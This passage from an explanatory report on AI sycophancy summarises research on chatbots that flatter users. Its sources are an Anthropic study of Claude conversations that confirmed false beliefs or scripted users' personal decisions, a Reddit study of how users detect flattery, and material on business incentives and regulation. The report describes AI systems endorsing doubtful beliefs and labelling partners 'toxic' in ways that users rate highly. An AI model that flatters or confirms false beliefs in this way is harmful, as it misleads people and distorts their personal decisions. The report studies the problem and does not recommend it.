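Conlon and Schwardmann also gave every model the same instructions, which asked for a friendly conversation and replies of about two sentences. This makes the models easier to compare, but it replaces the instructions that companies write for their own apps. OpenAI first responded to the April update by changing the instructions for its own app. As in the experiment, the messages weren't about users' own relationships.

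The raters found no considerations on either side in 24.4% of the replies. Conlon and Schwardmann scored these as evenly balanced, which is reasonable but may have hidden some differences between models.

### Patterns in real conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has records that outside auditors lack. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or a university, and Sharma had led the 2023 study of sycophancy described earlier.

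The team looked for conversations that could weaken people's own judgement because the chatbot confirmed false beliefs, the user left moral judgements to it, or the user let it make or script personal decisions. Flattery is the main cause of the first problem but not necessarily of the other two. For example, a chatbot that tells a woman "you must leave him" is giving an order, although it may also be telling her what she hoped to hear.

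To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for each pattern as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, and the team warns against treating the rates as precise.

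Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, the study's illustrative figure, that would be about 76,000 such conversations.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of one of the three patterns, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average over all uses understates the rate for personal advice.

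#### How the conversations developed

When the chatbot distorted someone's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, which a chatbot has little way of knowing. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it, and then made a larger claim that built on it, so most of these conversations grew more extreme. This is a feedback loop within a single conversation, much like the one Chandra and colleagues simulated, and it can happen without retraining the model.

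The other two patterns usually stayed level. People who asked for a moral verdict tended to ask repeatedly about the same situation, and the chatbot often responded by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". People who asked for scripts came back for the next message to send.

The team also looked for signs of actual harm. It found signs that the user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending her brother a cruel message that a chatbot wrote may never tell the chatbot.

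#### What users rated highly

To see how people felt about these conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Pattern | Usual course in the December sample | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe cases | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot confirms a doubtful belief | Grows more extreme | Above average | Above average |
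| User leaves a moral judgement to the chatbot | Stays level | Above average | Below average |
| User lets the chatbot make or script a personal decision | Stays level | Above average | Below average |

Users seem to have liked the risky conversations unless they later regretted the result. People who adopted a false belief usually didn't regret it because they still thought it was true. A company that trained on these ratings would therefore get the least warning about the errors users found most convincing.

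The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker one. Also, few people rate conversations, and those who do may differ from other users.

Anthropic's own reward model was more neutral towards risky answers than the raw ratings were. The team wrote 360 test conversations that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of risky ones. So a developer can avoid passing on users' full preference for risky answers, but standard training doesn't remove those answers.

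#### A rise over the year

Among the rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate level of any pattern rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before was probably not the only cause, because the rise took several months instead of happening suddenly.

More people were bringing personal subjects to Claude, but the share also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about basic errors, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma, McCain and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

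The rise doesn't contradict the lack of a clear trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's audit. They sent identical messages to every model, so their figures could change only if the models did, but in real use the people and their questions change too. If models stay equally agreeable while more users ask them to settle quarrels or confirm suspicions, the number of harmful conversations will grow even though the audit shows no trend. Neither project followed individual users across conversations, so neither shows whether a person comes to want more agreement over time.

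### How users notice flattery and respond to it

Users could correct the loop themselves by noticing flattery and avoiding it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) looked for this behaviour in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

Some users had devised sensible tests. One deliberately proposed weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways, gave the same text to another chatbot, or pretended that someone else was asking. These are informal versions of the test that reverses the user's leaning.

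Many people then tried to change the answers. They wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, or asked questions that gave no hint of what they hoped to hear. One person got a more balanced answer by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas than by asking whether bananas had made them ill. Others skipped the compliments, moved to another chatbot, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. A few suffered more than annoyance, including one user who gave up a project after deciding that ChatGPT's praise had been the only reason to believe in it.

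Other users valued the validation, especially those dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some said it had helped them recognise abuse. The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, about 9.5% was negative, and 8% concerned instructions to reduce it. They calculated these shares using word lists, which can misclassify irony or miss unusual phrasing, so the difference between 10% and 9.5% means little.

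These users show that people can detect flattery, but not how many do, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, and people who haven't noticed it have no reason to write one. Users can also test for flattery more easily with a business plan they know is bad than with a quarrel in which they believe they were right.

### Business incentives, user controls and rules

Users who switch to a franker chatbot give companies a reason to offer one, but OpenAI faced pressure in the other direction in late 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the attention to return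 visits by saying that people come back to a chatbot they find useful. That is often true, but return visits are an ambiguous signal, and they had also favoured HH.

How a company earns its money affects this pressure. Advertising income tends to rise with the time people spend, so a company that funds its chatbot through advertising benefits from longer use. A subscriber pays the same fee for one conversation a month or a hundred, which weakens the company's incentive to prolong them. The company still has an incentive to please subscribers, because they can cancel if they are unhappy, and paying customers were the ones who got GPT-4o back.

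Users can also affect the loop through their settings. By late 2025, ChatGPT users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly", which let them ask in advance for frankness or for more agreement. Turning off a chatbot's memory removes the stored profile, but not the tendencies the model learned from all users' ratings. OpenAI said of the April update that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

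In October 2025, an independent comparison by the charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But GPT-5 couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, which is where the Claude records showed false beliefs growing.

Existing law mostly covers other parts of the problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A similar option for chatbots would have the same limit as turning off memory. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to AI companies asking for safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers, including outside audits. Such audits could catch a flattering update before its release,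 which OpenAI's own tests failed to do in April 2025, but the letter doesn't make them a legal requirement.
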